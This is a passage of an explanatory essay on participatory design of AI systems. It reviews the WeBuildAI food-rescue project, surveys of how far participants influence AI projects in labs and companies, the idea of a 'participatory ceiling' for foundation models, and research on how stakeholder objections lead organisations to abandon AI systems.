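Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations that need it. Sending a donation to the nearest organisation shortens the volunteer's drive, but one further away may need the food more. Over a year, donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the nonprofit's staff designed an algorithm to choose the recipient of each donation.

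Each participant built a small computer model of how they would decide. When a donation comes in, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. The researchers chose this rule openly, whereas standard RLHF applies it without anyone having chosen it. In the invented example below, four models have one vote each. Each model's first choice gets two points, its second gets one and its last gets none.

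| Model built by | Food pantry (2 miles away, got food yesterday) | Youth club (5 miles away, got food last week) | Shelter (9 miles away, no food for a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Donor | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Recipient organisation | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Staff member | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The youth club wins, although two of the four models rank the shelter first. The nonprofit's staff then see the recommendation with an explanation, which helps them decide.

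When the researchers tested the real algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, and no less efficiently. Participants were confident that their models represented their beliefs, and they considered the combined algorithm fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the nonprofit's managers made decisions, which a satisfaction survey would probably have missed.

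This is good evidence that people without technical training can shape the central rule of an algorithm, not only its appearance. But a test on past donations can't show how drivers and recipients would react in daily use. The four groups did not include the people who eat the food, so their interests were represented mainly by the organisations that serve them. Lee and colleagues also warn that the method of building a model may influence the beliefs people express.

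Those beliefs can also change. Delgado and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had worked on an AI system for allocating resources and who compared modelling participants' values to "trying to hit a moving target". Participants might begin by wanting resources close to home, then wonder whether they should care about poverty as well. In a workshop, such a change of mind is a sign that people are learning from one another, but a model keeps voting according to the old opinion until someone updates it. The same researcher defended the method because nobody can vote a hundred times a day on where each delivery should go.

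*RescueLens* (2025), a later project, uses a language model to sort and act on feedback from 412 Food Rescue's volunteers. This may get problems fixed faster, but it doesn't give volunteers a vote on who gets the food.

### What eighty projects left open

WeBuildAI is unusual. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and recorded what the participants could influence.

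| What participants could influence | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| The user interface | 80 |
| The system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| The model itself, such as its inputs, its objective or its thresholds | 8 |
| Whether to use AI at all | 0 |

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the projects, often by recruiting whoever was easy to reach. Only 18 projects went back to the same people more than once, and only three kept community members involved from start to finish.

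An article on the OECD's AI website, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, appears to cite this review without naming it. The article mentions a "review of 80 participatory AI initiatives", and the number and main finding match. It calls the review recent, but the review dates from 2023 and covers research published before chatbots were in wide use.

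The zero in the last row partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. They looked for papers about designing AI systems, so a team whose participants had persuaded it not to use AI would have had no such paper to publish. The other rows are harder to explain this way, because these projects advertised their participation. Mushkani's 131 projects appear to have given participants more influence, but he included only projects with a documented way for stakeholders to influence decisions. His collection shows that stronger forms of participation exist, and the review of 80 papers gives a better idea of how rare they were in published research.

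### Inside the companies

In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) examined public participation in commercial AI labs. Between September 2022 and January 2023, they interviewed nine people who worked in such labs and three outside experts. Most interviewees could name participatory methods but had little direct experience of them. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, usually specialists rather than members of the public.

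The interviewees said that participation cost a lot and that nobody in particular was responsible for it. Many of their colleagues had never worked with community groups. Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned, since a rival could use it or a journalist could criticise it. One interviewee had brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company saw no useful result.

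Since these interviews, OpenAI and Anthropic have consulted the public on how their models should behave, and according to the OECD.AI article, every major lab now runs some kind of public consultation. But consultation was already the most common method in 2022, and its spread doesn't show that outsiders have gained any power to decide.

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) offer more recent evidence from a wider range of companies in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 governments, international bodies and other non-commercial organisations to find out which benefits these organisations gave as reasons to involve stakeholders. They then surveyed 130 people who worked on AI systems, interviewed ten of them, and judged how far current practice could deliver each benefit.

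| Expected benefit | Organisations that mention it, out of 29 | Contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting decision-making power | 26 | Very low |
| Understanding the setting where people will use the system | 26 | Medium, for some groups |
| Anticipating risks | 22 | Medium, for some groups |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
| Public scrutiny | 15 | Low, for some groups |

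Companies involved people mostly to improve their products. Of those surveyed, 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs and 48% wanted to make the system easier to use, but only 11% wanted to give a say to the people it would affect. The most common method was testing prototypes, which usually happens after the company has decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had seen users or other affected people help set a system's objective.

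Companies were least likely to involve people who are affected by a system but don't use it. About 32% of respondents said their system affected such people, yet only 11% involved them. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Expecting a system to affect a group made no significant difference to whether the company involved that group. The pharmacy chain would therefore probably test its chatbot with the daughter without speaking to her father.

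The ratings in the table are the researchers' own judgments, and most respondents came from a website that pays people to take part in studies. The recruitment notice also mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who cared about it. If so, ordinary practice may be worse than these figures suggest.

### A model for everyone

A developer of a food-delivery algorithm can find the people it will affect. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) argues that the developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others adapt to many tasks, can't find everyone that model will affect. The paper describes a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much influence any community can have over such a model.

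Participatory design depends on what people know about a particular place or job, but a foundation model is not built for a particular use, so participants end up discussing abstractions. Suresh and colleagues imagine a high-school teacher who is asked whether it matters more for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. She could contribute much more if asked about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom.

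The other reason is that control rests with the few organisations that have the data and computing power to build these models, and most of them are companies that answer to shareholders. A company that isn't legally liable for what happens downstream has less reason to share decisions with the people who might get hurt. Working with an advocacy group can even create new risks for the company, since the group may criticise it in public. According to Suresh and colleagues, publishing the model wouldn't remove the ceiling, because some central body would still have to build the model.

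One proposal is to move participation closer to where models are used. In each sector, such as health care or journalism, a body independent of the developer would maintain shared data, tests and rules. Local groups would then decide whether and how to use a model for a specific task.

One of their examples is software that transcribes medical appointments and drafts the notes. Patient organisations would pool recordings of different accents and dialects, use them to fine-tune a shared speech model, and list the errors that auditors should look for. An organisation in a mostly Black community might ask for checks on maternal care. A clinic and its patients could use those checks to decide whether they wanted the software at all. Pharmacists and patients could similarly maintain a list of dangerous drug combinations, and every pharmacy's chatbot would have to be tested on it.

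The sector body would save each clinic from repeating the same work, and it could bargain with developers on behalf of many users. But Suresh and colleagues give only hypothetical examples, and they acknowledge that powerful companies could capture such a body and that it is unclear who would be responsible when a fault in the underlying model harmed a patient.

### The proposal against recent cases

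Cases from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the argument about control. For example, OpenAI chose the prompts for its survey on the Model Spec and made the final decisions. But the survey weakens the argument about abstraction, because participants ranked answers to specific requests. People can judge a speech that a general-purpose model writes about a particular senator without imagining every other use of the model.

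The return of GPT-4o in August 2025 is another partial exception, since OpenAI evidently does respond to one community, its paying customers. People without a subscription had much less leverage.

Microsoft's workshops with disabled people, which led to the DisaBench test, are closer to what Suresh and colleagues propose, because they focused on one area of life. But a developer ran the project, whereas Suresh and colleagues want nonprofits, unions or local governments to be in charge.

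The OECD.AI article describes two projects that go further, because communities are supposed to keep their authority after launch. Most participatory projects hand control back at that point to whoever built or commissioned the system. In Malawi, researchers from New York University and local partners are building a system for reporting crises by voice. They intend community councils to oversee its data, its updates and where it is used. In the Philippines, the researchers are working with Kalinga State University on a collection of Indigenous knowledge whose use the communities would control.

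A member of the research team wrote the article and calls the projects early-stage experiments, so they aren't yet evidence that the approach works. In Malawi, travel, translation and payments to participants exceed a typical budget for developing an AI system. Councils also take time to reach decisions, which is a serious drawback in an emergency, and a council may not represent everyone in its community.

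Developers can also change or withdraw a model that other groups have built on, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A clinic and its patients might spend a year designing a tool around a model and then lose it through a decision they had no part in. Biologists who had agreed on careful rules for using Claude Fable 5 would still have been subject to Anthropic's filter. A sector body could negotiate for longer notice of changes, or choose a model with downloadable weights and keep its own copy.

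### When objections stop a system

Suresh and colleagues want communities to be able to refuse a system altogether. *To Build or Not to Build?*, by Shreya Chappidi and Jatinder Singh, provides some evidence on how often objections stop a system. They searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned a system. Stakeholder feedback contributed to about half of these decisions (48 in the paper's text, 45 in one of its tables).

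This feedback typically consisted of anger on social media, criticism from civil rights or privacy groups, and investigative journalism. It seldom resembled a design workshop. In 77 of the 91 cases, the system was already in use, so people outside the organisation had usually stopped it by protesting after launch, when it may already have done harm.

Chappidi and Singh also surveyed practitioners to learn about systems that never became public. The 28 respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been abandoned. Stakeholder feedback was a factor in eight of these 17 cases, technical problems during development in 14, and lack of resources in nine. In one of the five cases where the organisation carried on, a respondent had warned that the model might invent facts, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

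Neither set of cases shows how often feedback was decisive. The database mostly covers scandals that reached the news, the survey was small, and most cases involved several factors. Organisations may also prefer to give a less embarrassing reason for their decisions. Chappidi and Singh report that when Stanford University took down Alpaca, a language model that critics had linked to misinformation, its spokesperson cited the cost of maintaining it.

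A project that has been stopped may also be revived. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme, but years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Several practitioners expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects once they had more time or staff.

Most of the practitioners knew of no formal procedure for deciding whether to build a system. Without one, an organisation may have no meeting at which an outsider could say no. Chappidi and Singh suggest arguing for early consultation on grounds of cost as well as ethics, since it looks cheap compared with scrapping a finished system.

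### Publicity, unpaid work and two-hour workshops

Critics use the term "participation washing" for projects that claim to include people without giving them any influence. Data & Society's *Participation, Agency, and Algorithmic Accountability* warns that organisations may ignore public input or use it as permission for a bad outcome. One lab employee whom Groves and colleagues interviewed parodied the company's reasoning as "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine", and recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

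Participation can also be unpaid work. People who test a prototype find its faults, and people who describe their lives to a design team supply knowledge that the company can sell. People whose writing ends up in training data contribute even more and may not know it. Ajmani and colleagues argue that meaningful participation has to begin with informing people, because they can't consent to something they don't know about. They also think consent isn't enough, since someone can agree to hand over her data and still have no say in how a company uses it.

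Practitioners reply that they have little time or money. A researcher interviewed by Delgado and colleagues admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but argued that this was better than nothing. University researchers have to publish quickly and may lose their funding before they can build a relationship with a community. Some teams save time by asking colleagues to stand in for affected people from similar backgrounds, although someone who works at a technology company may have quite different needs.

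They also point to expertise. One researcher said that community members can't discuss design choices until someone explains what each choice would do. This is a better reason to spend part of a workshop on explanations, as the designers of WeBuildAI did when they gave people a way to build their own models, than to exclude people from decisions about a system's purpose. The father on warfarin doesn't need to understand language models to say that he would rather call a pharmacist. Meg Young, one of Suresh's co-authors, argues that affected communities can direct developers toward real problems, which would make their products more valuable.

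A two-hour workshop may be enough to find a confusing button. But Delgado and colleagues point out that it can be worse than nothing if it uses up people's goodwill or takes the place of a more serious process. A company with a tight deadline could still pay participants and tell them beforehand which decisions they can affect. If only the screen layout is still undecided, the company shouldn't later present the workshop as public approval of the product.

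Few companies will do much more than this while participation costs them money and brings in none. Kallina and colleagues therefore suggest legally requiring an assessment at the very start of a project, in which the company would report how affected people helped set the system's purpose. A company could write this report for show, so a regulator would also need to ask the participants whether it matched their experience.
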